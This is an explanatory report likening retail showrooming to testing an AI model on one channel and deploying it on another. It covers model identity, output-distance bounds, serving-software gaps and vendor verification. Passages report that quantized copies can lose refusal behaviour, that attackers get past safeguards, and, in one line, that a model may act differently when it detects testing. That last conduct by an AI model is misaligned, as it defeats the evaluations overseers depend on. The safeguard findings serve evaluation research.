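# Showrooming and AI evaluation: testing a model through one channel and deploying it through another

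## Showrooming and its counterpart in AI testing

Showrooming is the practice of examining a product in a physical shop and then buying it elsewhere, usually online and for less. Similarly, developers, auditors and researchers test an AI model through one channel, and then they or other people use it through another. A channel is the route by which someone reaches a product or a model, such as a shop, a website, the model maker's own online service, another company's service, or a downloaded copy. The comparison is this report's own, and it raises the question of whether test results from one channel still apply to the model that people reach through another.

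### Showrooming and webrooming in retail

The word "showrooming" dates from about 2010, when American retail analysts and journalists began to call the electronics chain Best Buy a "showroom for Amazon", according to *Showrooming and the Rise of the Mobile-Assisted Shopper* (Quint, Rogers and Ferguson, 2013). A customer would look at a television at Best Buy, perhaps ask an employee about it, and then order it from Amazon. Quint and colleagues surveyed shoppers who used smartphones and found that a lower price online was by far the most common reason for doing this. Only about a quarter had planned from the start to buy online.

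A Gallup poll in November 2013 found that 40% of American adults had at some time visited a shop just to learn about a product they intended to buy online (Swift, 2013, *"Showrooming" Affecting U.S. Retail Sales*). Smartphones had only just become common then, so the figure is no guide to how people shop now. Retailers worried because the shop paid for the display and the staff while another seller made the sale. *Competitive Strategies for Brick-and-Mortar Stores to Counter "Showrooming"* treats this as free riding, which means benefiting from a service that someone else paid for.

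Webrooming, the reverse of showrooming, means researching a product online but buying it in person (Van Grove, 2016, *Almost everyone shops online, but most people still prefer physical stores*). Earlier studies reviewed in *Antecedents of Webrooming in Omnichannel Retailing* attribute the habit to the internet's quick access to a great deal of information and to the better service and lower risk of buying in a shop. People who test AI models have a similar reason to test in one channel and deploy in another, because the best place to examine a model is often not the cheapest or most convenient place to use it.

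### Weights, hosts and access

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its output is good. The weights and the software that runs them determine what the model writes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers save many checkpoints during training and may later release more than one under similar names.

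A model's name can therefore refer to more than one set of weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about a checkpoint (the exact released weights), a variant (such as a version tuned to follow instructions) and a whole family of related models. For example, two people who report results for "Qwen3", a family of models from Alibaba, may have tested different weights.

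Some makers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an API or similar means. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A customer's program sends the model a prompt over the internet and gets text back, and the customer pays by the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

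A host is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it developed the model. An endpoint is one address at which one host serves one model in one configuration. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) identifies an endpoint by six things: the host, the model, the product version on sale, the numerical precision, the method of choosing the next token, and the region. A host can run several endpoints for the same model. For example, OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation says that DeepInfra offers Google's Gemma 4 31B at one endpoint with its numbers stored in eight bits each and at another under the label "turbo". Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster or more cheaply.

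An access regime is what a tester or user may see and do with a model, including which safeguards are on. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of the investigator's job. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and the record of how the developer trained them. The meaning of "grey-box access" is less settled, so any mention of it needs clarification. In *AI Forensics*, it means access to the logs and settings of a deployed system but not the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limited view of those internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

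Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use: training a model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers combine safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. Because filters are separate from the model's weights, a company can offer the same checkpoint to one person with the filters on and to another with them off.

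### Three counterparts

The roles in a shop line up only partly with the roles in AI testing.

| Case | Who inspects, and where | Who relies on the result | Who supplies the product in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showrooming | A shopper, in a shop | The same shopper | An online retailer |
| Cheaper host | An application developer, on the model maker's own service | The same developer | A different host |
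| Special access | An auditor, on a version that the model maker provides | The model maker, governments and the public | The model maker |
| Reseller | A researcher, through an unofficial reseller | Readers interested in the official model | The official service |

Moving to a cheaper host comes closest to ordinary showrooming. Suppose a firm wants to build a customer-service assistant on Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026. It tries the model on Kimi's own service, likes the answers, and looks for a better price. In autumn 2026, *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the Japanese edition of a price and speed comparison by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed 17 endpoints for the model at 13 hosts. The cheapest charged $1.72 per million tokens, averaged across token types, and the most expensive charged about 2.7 times as much. Kimi's own listed price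 was $2.31 for the same model at a lower effort setting. At those prices, the firm would save about a quarter by moving to the cheapest host. The spread can be wider. Gao and colleagues found 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at prices from $0.20 to $0.65.

Switching to another host may not save money. In the sample that Li and colleagues collected in the last quarter of 2025, most list prices for popular models were close to the model maker's own. They still calculated that spreading about 1.5 million requests for one model, Qwen3-32B, over suitable hosts cut the bill from 7,355 yuan to 4,577, or 37.8%. In this calculation, they did not check whether the cheaper hosts' answers were as good. Several of the authors work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, a conflict of interest they declare.

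Even here, the comparison with a shop is loose. Kimi both makes the model and lets customers try it, whereas Best Buy did not make the televisions it displayed. Kimi also charges for the tokens used in test prompts, so it earns a little from a visitor who goes on to buy elsewhere. The host loads the published weights into its own software on its own machines, so in that sense it does part of the manufacturing, unlike a seller who ships a finished product from a warehouse.

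Some buyers do not choose the host. OpenRouter, for example, sends each customer request to one of many hosts. By default, it compares the hosts' prices, speed and reliability in recent traffic, then picks one at random, giving those that compare well a higher chance. Two customers could therefore ask the same question on the same afternoon and get answers from different companies.

Testing is less like shopping when auditors get special access to a model. An auditor here is an outside organisation that examines a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, often before release. Charnock and colleagues write that a model maker can give auditors a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the power to switch off filters, or checkpoints from various points in training. Auditors have good reason to test something other than the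 public version, because its refusals and filters can hide what the model is able to do, and these safeguards sometimes fail. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers in 2025 got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

The biggest difference between an auditor and a showroomer is that the auditor wants the tested and deployed versions to differ, whereas the showroomer counts on their being identical. In this respect, the auditor is more like an engineer who tests a car's brakes with the electronic assistance switched off. The auditor also isn't looking for a bargain and buys nothing in that role. One company supplies both versions, and no rival seller profits from the inspection. Some differences between the versions are unintended, however. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that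 the version auditors saw is no longer close to the one the public gets.

In the reseller case the order is reversed, and researchers test a model through the unofficial channel. Official services can be expensive, hard to pay for, or closed to whole countries; OpenAI does not offer its API directly in China, Russia or Iran. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resale services that claim to give access to a named commercial model without documenting where it comes from. They traced 17 such services to 187 research papers by looking for code that replaced the official service's address with the reseller's but kept the official model's name. A paper that relies on such code will report results for "GPT-5", and its readers will assume they describe the GPT-5 that OpenAI sells.

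Zhang and colleagues object that when researchers use a reseller, neither the author nor the reader can tell whether the named model produced the results. They do not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, given the obstacles researchers face. Their objection also excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and routing services such as OpenRouter that disclose where requests go. In shop terms, the researcher buys from a market stall, examines the purchase at home, and publishes a review of the brand. This differs from showrooming because there is no showroom and the people who rely on the inspection are strangers to the researcher.

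### The transfer argument

In each case, someone relies on a test result from one channel to make a decision about another. This step is transfer, and the argument for it has three premises.

1. The second channel supplies the model that was tested.
2. The model stays the same while it is in use.
3. The model behaves in use as it did under test.

Therefore the test result holds for the deployment.

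For the reseller, the channels swap places: the official service has to supply the model that answered the researcher's prompts.

The premises can fail separately. A host might load exactly the right weights on the day a customer signs up and replace them a month later. A model might stay exactly the same and still act differently in use, because real users ask for things the testers never tried or because the model detects signs that it is being tested. All three premises can also hold when the test itself was poor, and then a poor result carries over to the deployed model.

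How closely the tested and deployed versions must match depends on the decision. A firm that needs an assistant to answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and saw it answer 95 correctly on the model maker's service, can accept a slightly worse copy. An auditor checking for dangerous abilities can accept a larger mismatch, provided the tested version is less restricted than the deployed one. If a version without refusals cannot carry out a dangerous task even with all available help, adding refusals to the same weights should not give it the ability. But a public version's refusal is weak evidence that it cannot do the task, since it may be able to do it and still decline.

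A shopper buying a boxed television can usually take all three premises for granted. The factory makes thousands of sets to one design and prints a model number on every box, so the shopper can match the number on the shelf with the number on the website. A shopper who receives the wrong set will notice at once and can send it back. Target, an American chain, tried to fight showrooming by making it harder to match models across shops. Quint and colleagues report that in January 2012 its chief executive wrote to suppliers suggesting that they create models only Target would sell. Inspecting such a model in the aisle would be of little use to a customer who wanted to buy elsewhere, because no other shop would stock it.

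Once the television is on the wall, it belongs to the buyer, and nobody alters it apart from an occasional software update. It also cannot detect whether the person watching is a browsing customer or an owner. A shop may run its display sets in an especially bright picture mode, but the owner can choose the same mode at home.

Someone who pays for a hosted model receives only its output. The weights stay on the host's machines, where the host can change them or the software around them at any time. The model's name is the closest equivalent to a product's model number, but even an accurate name leaves much about the hosted version unspecified. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists reasons why one model can behave differently at different hosts, including quantization, default settings for choosing tokens, the handling of long inputs, limits on length and the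 software that reads prompts.

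## What makes two copies of a model the same

Even for televisions and other shop goods, model numbers are a less reliable way to tell whether two products are the same than they seem. Nearly identical products can have different model numbers, and one brand name can cover several different products.

### Lookalikes in retail

Costco, an American warehouse chain, sells televisions under model numbers that ordinary electronics shops do not use. Consumer Reports' *Should You Buy a TV at Costco?* gives the example of an LG set from about 2022, sold as the OLED65C2AUA at Costco and the OLED65C2PUA at Best Buy. The two had identical overall scores in the magazine's tests, and both cost just under $1,600. Because the numbers differed, a shop with a price-matching promise did not have to match Costco's price. Most such pairs perform very similarly, but sometimes the retailer asks the maker for a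 different remote control, tuner or sound system. Shoppers cannot tell from the number alone whether the sets differ in this way. According to Which?'s *Confused by TV model names?*, the last characters of an LG name can mark a retailer's own model or just another colour.

*The two products may be identical, but they are not the same*, a post on a Microsoft developers' blog, describes a furniture maker that prints different numbers on identical sofas sold to two stores to prevent price matching. The brand is invented and the writer had only read about the practice, so the post isn't evidence of how common it is.

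Outlet shops have the opposite problem. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns that manufacturers may make goods exclusively for outlets and that the quality may differ. Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer group, sent staff to the outlets of 40 brands and asked all 40 companies what their outlets sold. One company replied. The group's guide, updated in June 2026, reports that about half the brands ran outlets that sold only or mostly goods made for outlets. For example, Banana Republic's main shops had a cotton shirtdress for $198, while its factory website had one for $75 that used less fabric, in a synthetic blend. Its tag gave $140 as a comparison price. Some brands mark the difference with a coded symbol, such as the two small diamonds under the name on a J. Crew Factory label.

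Manufacturers have a reason to make many versions of a product. Bergen, Dutta and Shugan (1996), in *Branded variants*, argue that doing so mainly benefits retailers. When a Seiko watch comes in more versions, with different bands and chimes, shoppers find it harder to compare shops, and fewer of them try. Shops then compete less and are more willing to stock the brand and provide service with it. In data from three retailers in 14 product categories, brands with more variants often had wider availability and more service, which fits this account. Target's request to its suppliers for models of its own follows the same reasoning.

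A shopper who doubts that two products are the same can at least read the fabric label or compare specifications, but the customer of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights. It helps to define "the same model" before asking whether a second channel supplies the one that was tested.

### Six meanings of "the same model"

| Meaning | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | The maker and the generation | Size, training and ability |
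| Same variant | The named version | The exact weights behind the name |
| Same checkpoint | Every weight | Added instructions, filters, serving software |
| Same endpoint | The host and its configuration | Whatever the host changes later |
| Same output distribution | The probability of every output to every prompt | Weights, price and speed |
| Close enough | Results on one task, within a margin | Everything else |

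Models with the same family name can differ greatly in size. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights and Qwen3-235B-A22B has about 235 billion, so a test of the larger model is poor evidence about the smaller.

A variant name is narrower, but Li and colleagues warn that it does not prove a third-party host runs the published checkpoint. The host may have trained the weights further, added a watermark (a hidden pattern that makes the model's text recognisable later), or passed requests to a related variant. Quantization is a borderline case, because a host that rounds the published weights to eight bits each starts from the right checkpoint but runs different weights. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether that is "the same checkpoint", so a tester does better to report the precision.

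Two hosts can serve identical weights and still give different outputs if one adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message. If the prompt says "answer in one sentence", a request for an explanation will almost never get the same output from both hosts. A customer who tested the model without that prompt and needs a full page of explanation would no longer be getting the product they tested. The prompt doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know what the weights can do once someone downloads them, because that person can leave it out.

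Two copies of a model with identical weights can give slightly different output probabilities for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the software and on which other requests the machine is processing. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested several routines for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Two routines returned the same probabilities every time a query ran alone, but not when it ran alongside other requests. Comparing an endpoint with itself can therefore show a difference. Averaging over many repetitions shrank the apparent gap between one pair of routines to the level of this noise, but a real difference remained between another pair.

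In *Token Arena*, Gao and colleagues define the model by its endpoint, which includes how the model is served as well as its weights. Li and colleagues define a broader "service object" with eight parts: the variant or checkpoint label, the host, the interface for sending requests, the usable input length, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. Several of these matter even when the model's text would be perfect. For example, a program that reviews long contracts cannot use an endpoint whose input limit is too short for them. Li and colleagues also found hosts that responded to failed requests with an empty message and a success code. A test script that doesn't check for this would record the failure as a blank answer from the model.

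Because the definition includes the time, reading it strictly would make Monday's endpoint and Tuesday's different objects, and a test result would apply only to the moment of the test. The definition is good for labelling a result, but deciding whether the result still holds also requires judging which changes matter.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares outputs. Language models usually choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so one prompt can produce many outputs. Two channels are the same in this sense if every output has the same probability on both. Checking only the most likely token can miss a difference. If one channel answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the other answers A 90% and B 10%, a test that always takes the most likely answer will get A from both, but customers who use the normal random setting will get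 B more often from the first.

Equal benchmark scores are even weaker evidence that two copies are the same. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one fails on questions 1 to 20 and the other on questions 21 to 40. Their scores match, but on 40 questions only one of them is right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found a real case when they compared Llama 3.1 8B as served by the company Perplexity with a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Both did about equally badly on a programming test, but Perplexity's version wrote faulty code and the compressed copy wrote nonsense.

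For most decisions, a copy only needs to be close enough to the original. Gao and colleagues compare an endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of the model maker's own service, if there is one, and convert the difference into a fidelity score out of 100. A score of 99.5 or more counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. Using the same thresholds for every purpose is convenient for a public ranking, but a customer needs to know how much the results on a particular task could change.

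### How far a score can move

Total variation distance measures how much the output distributions of two channels differ. For any yes-or-no question about an output, such as whether it contains the right answer or runs to more than 100 words, we can compare how often the answer is yes on each channel. The total variation distance is the largest gap over all such questions. It is 0 if the two channels have the same output distribution and 1 if no output can come from both.

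In symbols, if P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of output y on the two channels, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. If one channel answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the other answers A 68% and B 32%, the distance is half of 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.02.

Now give each output a score s(y) between 0 and 1. The difference between the expected scores, meaning the averages over endlessly many runs, is

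Σ s(y) × (P(y) − Q(y)).

Where P(y) is larger than Q(y), the term is at most P(y) − Q(y), because no score exceeds 1. Everywhere else, the term is at most 0, because no score is negative. The positive gaps add up to the total variation distance, so the expected score under P can exceed the expected score under Q by at most that distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. The limit holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over a set of prompts, as long as both channels get the same prompts and the same scoring.

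The firm that needs 80 correct answers in 100 and expects 95 can therefore accept a distance of up to 0.15. Chance also affects the score in a real test, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score 76 or 84 on 100 questions.

A small distance ensures similar scores, but two copies can also score similarly when the distance between them is large. The host that asks for one-sentence answers, for example, may be at a distance close to 1 from the model maker's service and still get just as many facts right.

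Price and colleagues prefer total variation distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues use for their fidelity score. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so it becomes infinite if one channel can produce something the other never does. This happens easily, for example when one host samples from the 20 most likely tokens and another from the 30 most likely. Total variation distance hardly changes in that case because the extra tokens are rare.

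### Short tests and long tasks

Small differences can add up over a long output. Suppose that after every possible beginning, the two channels' probabilities for the next token are at most a distance e apart. Imagine generating two outputs side by side, one from each channel, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. While the texts are still identical, the next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − e. After L tokens, the texts are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^L. The distance between the channels' full outputs cannot exceed the chance that the linked texts have parted, so it is at most

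1 − (1 − e)^L.

With e = 0.001, a gap of one in a thousand per token, the limit grows like this:

| Length of output | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.5% |
| 50 tokens | 4.9% |
| 500 tokens | 39% |
| 2,000 tokens | 86% |

A multiple-choice test with five-token answers could therefore show a difference of at most half a percentage point between these channels. On a 2,000-token task, the same two channels could in principle differ by 86 points, and matching results on the short test do almost nothing to rule out a difference that large. When a model works through a task in many steps, L is the total number of tokens it writes across all of them. Keeping the limit to 2% over 2,000 tokens would require a per-token gap of at most about one in 100,000.

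These figures are a worst case. For a proof about the difficulty of measuring the distance, Price and colleagues constructed a pair of artificial models that nearly always write the same fixed token but have a small chance at each step of writing something else. If the two models never write the same alternative, the distance reaches the limit exactly.

Real channels will usually be closer than this, because the calculation applies the largest gap to every token, even though many tokens, such as the end of a long word, are nearly certain. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) accounts for this by proving that the distance between full outputs is at most the sum of the token-by-token distances, averaged over outputs from one channel. If the gap is 0.001 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere, the limit for 2,000 tokens drops from 86% to 20%. Many differences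 in wording also don't affect the score, such as a proof using "hence" instead of "thus".

A single wrong digit can ruin a long calculation. Gao and colleagues report that eight-bit and 16-bit endpoints differed by 4 to 7 points on mathematics and programming tests, but showed no gap on a multiple-choice knowledge test. This fits the argument that small differences matter more in longer tasks, though the longer tasks may also simply be harder.

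A tester can measure the distance directly, but this takes many requests. For channels that reveal their token probabilities, Price and colleagues propose generating outputs on one channel and calculating how likely each would have been on both. By their formula, estimating the distance to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 outputs. If each output is 2,000 tokens long, that means nearly 28 million requests for next-token probabilities. If a channel returns only text, the number of requests their method needs grows with the square of the output length.

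### A worked example with a rare failure

Suppose a shop wants an assistant that never grants a refund against the shop's policy. It runs 3,000 independent trials on the model maker's own service, using requests drawn at random from those its customers send, and sees no wrongful refunds. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

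The shop then moves to a cheaper host whose outputs are at a distance of 2% from the originals. Whether a refund was wrongful is a yes-or-no question, so the failure rate can rise by as much as 2 percentage points, which raises the limit to 2.1%. In 100,000 conversations, there could be up to 2,100 wrongful refunds, compared with about 100 under the limit from the test.

The actual rate would be that high only if nearly all the differences between the hosts were wrongful refunds. This is unlikely if the differences come from rounding, but more plausible if the new host truncates long inputs and so loses the refund policy in 2% of conversations.

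A difference of 2% would hardly matter to the firm that needs 80 correct answers in 100, but here it raises the limit from 0.1% to 2.1%. To keep the limit at 0.2%, the shop would have to know that the distance between the channels was no more than 0.1%. Estimating it that precisely with the method of Price and colleagues would take about 1.8 million outputs. Another 3,000 trials on the new host, again without a failure, would bring the limit back to 0.1%. For rare failures, repeating the test takes far fewer outputs than proving that the channels match.

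All of this assumes that the requests stay the same. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, which never came up in the trials. One request in 20 is now about gift cards, and the assistant wrongly refunds half of those. The failure rate is then at least 2.5%, even if the two channels are identical.

The total variation distance between the trial requests and the requests in use also adds to the limit. If that distance is 5%, and the channels stay within 2% of each other on the new requests too, the limit becomes 0.1% + 2% + 5%, or 7.1%. A new system prompt also changes the requests, because it is part of what the model reads. If it goes in front of every request, no full prompt in use matches one from the trials, so the distance is 100% and the calculation guarantees nothing, even with the same weights on the same machine.

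The number of trials can be misleading as well. Thirty requests repeated 100 times each also make 3,000 trials, but the shop learns about only 30 requests. And a customer who wants an undeserved refund will keep rewording their request until it works, not pick requests at random.

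## The same weights served by different companies

The first premise of the transfer argument is that the second channel supplies the tested model. This is most likely to hold for open-weight models, because every host can download the same published weights. Hosts can still get different results from those weights without lying about what they sell.

### From published weights to an answer

When a customer asks the shop's refund assistant for their money back, the host's software turns the conversation into tokens, runs the model, picks the output tokens one at a time, and passes the result to the shop's systems. The host's choices at each step can change the answer.

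The first choice is the precision of the weights. Makers often publish weights at 16 bits each, in a format called BF16. Rounding them to eight bits, for example in the FP8 format, halves the memory they need. A four-bit copy has only 16 possible values for each weight and takes about a quarter of the original memory. Every rounding error slightly changes the calculations that follow. But Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released *Kimi K2.6* in a four-bit format, according to its model page, so a host that runs it in four bits is running what Moonshot published.

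Hosts can also compress the cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. In *Kimi K2.6*, a setup guide for the widely used serving program SGLang, the default configuration for AMD chips stores the cache in eight bits, which saves memory but slightly reduces accuracy. Two hosts can therefore both truthfully advertise four-bit weights and still calculate differently.

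Next, the host's software formats the conversation. The model was trained on text with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and its maker publishes a prompt template that inserts them. If the software drops or adds a marker, the model receives text unlike what it was trained on.

Long conversations may also exceed what an endpoint can handle. Gao and colleagues tested endpoints for gpt-oss-120B on long documents and found that the longest input at which an endpoint kept at least 90% accuracy ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens.

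Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each output token, "top-p" restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, and a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. If the customer doesn't choose these settings or a maximum output length, the serving software uses its defaults, which vary widely. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) found that vLLM, an open-source serving program, stopped after 16 tokens by default, while Ollama, another such program, had no limit. Sixteen tokens is about a dozen words, which is too few for most explanations.

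Some models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120B scored 80% on a mathematics contest when run on Microsoft's Azure service, but 93.3% on most other hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, quotes a Microsoft employee who explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored requests for high reasoning effort and run everything at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%.

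Many applications let the model call tools. A tool call is structured text that requests an action from other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The host's software has to recognise the call, extract the tool's name and the details, and pass them on in the format set by the tool's schema (its list of required fields).

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on that program, shows how badly these last steps can go wrong. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's copy made 218. There were three faults:

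- For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those template settings that the template code openly declares. It therefore dropped the setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model simply continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a list containing an empty text. The template expected plain text, so it printed the code for the list into the prompt.
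- Kimi K2 expects each tool call to carry an identifier in a particular format. When an earlier call in the conversation used another format, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM then crashed while reading the identifier and threw the call away.

Moonshot corrected its template, and the engineer's next run produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts (the post also gives the number as 971). In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only tokens that fit the offered tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

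The Enforcer affects whether test results carry over to another host because it is not part of the weights. A developer who tests tool calls on Moonshot's service is testing the weights and the Enforcer together. Another host without the Enforcer can load exactly the right weights and still do worse.

### Changing only the software

Live hosts differ in many of these ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which cause matters most. Two studies from 2026 kept the model fixed and changed the software.

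In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on five serving programs and on Transformers, a standard library used as the reference. They kept the chip, the 16-bit precision and the prompts the same, sent one request at a time, and always took the most likely token. They tested each model on four benchmarks, which gave 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

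The largest gap between the best and worst program was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model trained to reason in steps, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on Transformers and 61.9% on Ollama. The median gap across the 20 combinations was much smaller, at 3.3 points, and eight combinations had gaps below 1.5 points.

Most of the extreme gap had simple causes. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker even when instructed to leave the prompt alone, and it applied a repetition penalty. Removing the marker raised the model's score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The penalty may have lowered the score so much because a model working through a sum has to write the same numbers several times.

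Smaller differences remained once the prompts and settings matched. For example, serving programs save time by reusing calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. Switching off this reuse raised the same model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points (seven questions) in one program, Ollama, and lowered it by 0.5 points (one question) in another, llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no such optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores, so a tester can't correct for the software by adding a fixed number of points.

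The difference in scores also understates how many answers changed. Ollama and Transformers gave different answers to 27% of the mathematics questions, but their scores differed by only 16.6 points, because some answers changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

Masoudian and colleagues used smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, but also varied the settings. They ran three models through five frameworks on six benchmarks, first with matched settings and no randomness, and finally with each framework's defaults. In the matched runs, the effect depended heavily on the model. Scores for Google's Gemma differed from the reference by at most one point on average, while those for Meta's Llama differed by 5.5 points on Ollama and 4.9 on LangChain. LangChain used the same weights as the reference but handled the prompt differently.

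The variance between frameworks was 0.00074 in the matched runs and 0.00190 with default settings. Masoudian and colleagues therefore attribute about 39% of the variation that a user would see to the framework itself, and the rest to random sampling and differing defaults. The framework's share looks small because variance is in squared units. In points, the typical spread was 1.7 with matched settings and 2.6 with defaults. Specifying every setting would therefore remove only part of the variation between frameworks.

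Neither study measured commercial hosts, which serve larger models to many customers at once and often modify the software. The studies do show that gaps of a few points can arise even when the weights are unchanged.

### Refusals in quantized copies

A copy of a model with rounded weights can keep its general ability but lose some of its safeguards. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six small models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by no more than two points, while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a four-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

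Seven of these nine copies were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for producing four-bit weights. Kadadekar tested 11 such copies in all, so most of them had the problem. The refusal rate changed by no more than 3 points in any of the five-, six- and eight-bit copies. An AI model labelled the answers, and a second one agreed with it on 90% of the 11,470 answers it checked. That agreement is reassuring about the large drops but less so about changes of a few points.

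Quantization can also make refusals more common. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found shifts in both directions. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusal training, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at four. The four-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. For Qwen2.5 3B, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The 16-bit original wrote harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the four-bit copy in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

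Kaya also measured how much of this could be noise. An eight-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, which should be nearly identical to the original, got a different label on 10% of the harmful requests. But the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. So a customer who tries ten risky prompts on a new host and finds that one gets a different response has learned very little, and would need enough prompts to compare the overall rates.

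To test whether the size of the rounding errors caused the shift, Kaya shuffled them among the weights, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern. The effects of the shuffled errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion, so the shift depended on which weights the method rounded up and which it rounded down. Another common four-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

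This helps explain why the two studies report opposite results for the same model. In Kadadekar's data, an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate for direct harmful requests 23 points lower than the original's. Kaya's standard four-bit copy of the same model became more cautious with disguised requests, but an AWQ copy did not show that change. Customers cannot tell from the number of bits on a host's price list which kind of copy they will get.

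Most of the copies in both studies are the kind people run on their own machines. Neither study tested the large models that commercial hosts sell, which may be more robust. Software alone can also affect safety. In a test by Pape and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on one model's safeguards varied by 8.9 points between serving programs, with the weights unchanged. An auditor who has measured refusals on the original should therefore measure them again on any copy whose refusals matter.

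### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

After releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot AI received complaints about the model's tool calls and found large differences between hosts. It responded with a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official service on two measures.

The first is agreement on when to call a tool. If the official service calls a tool in response to a request and the host does too, that counts as a match. Precision is the share of the host's calls that match, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also makes. Moonshot combines the two into a score called F1:

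F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of calls the two services made. The second measure is schema accuracy, the share of a host's tool calls that have the required form.

Some results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, from November 15, 2025 were:

| Service | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
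| Moonshot (official) | 1,958 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 73% or more |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 99.0% | 73% or more |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.9% | 73% or more |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | 73% or more |
| Novita | 1,778 | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 68.1% |

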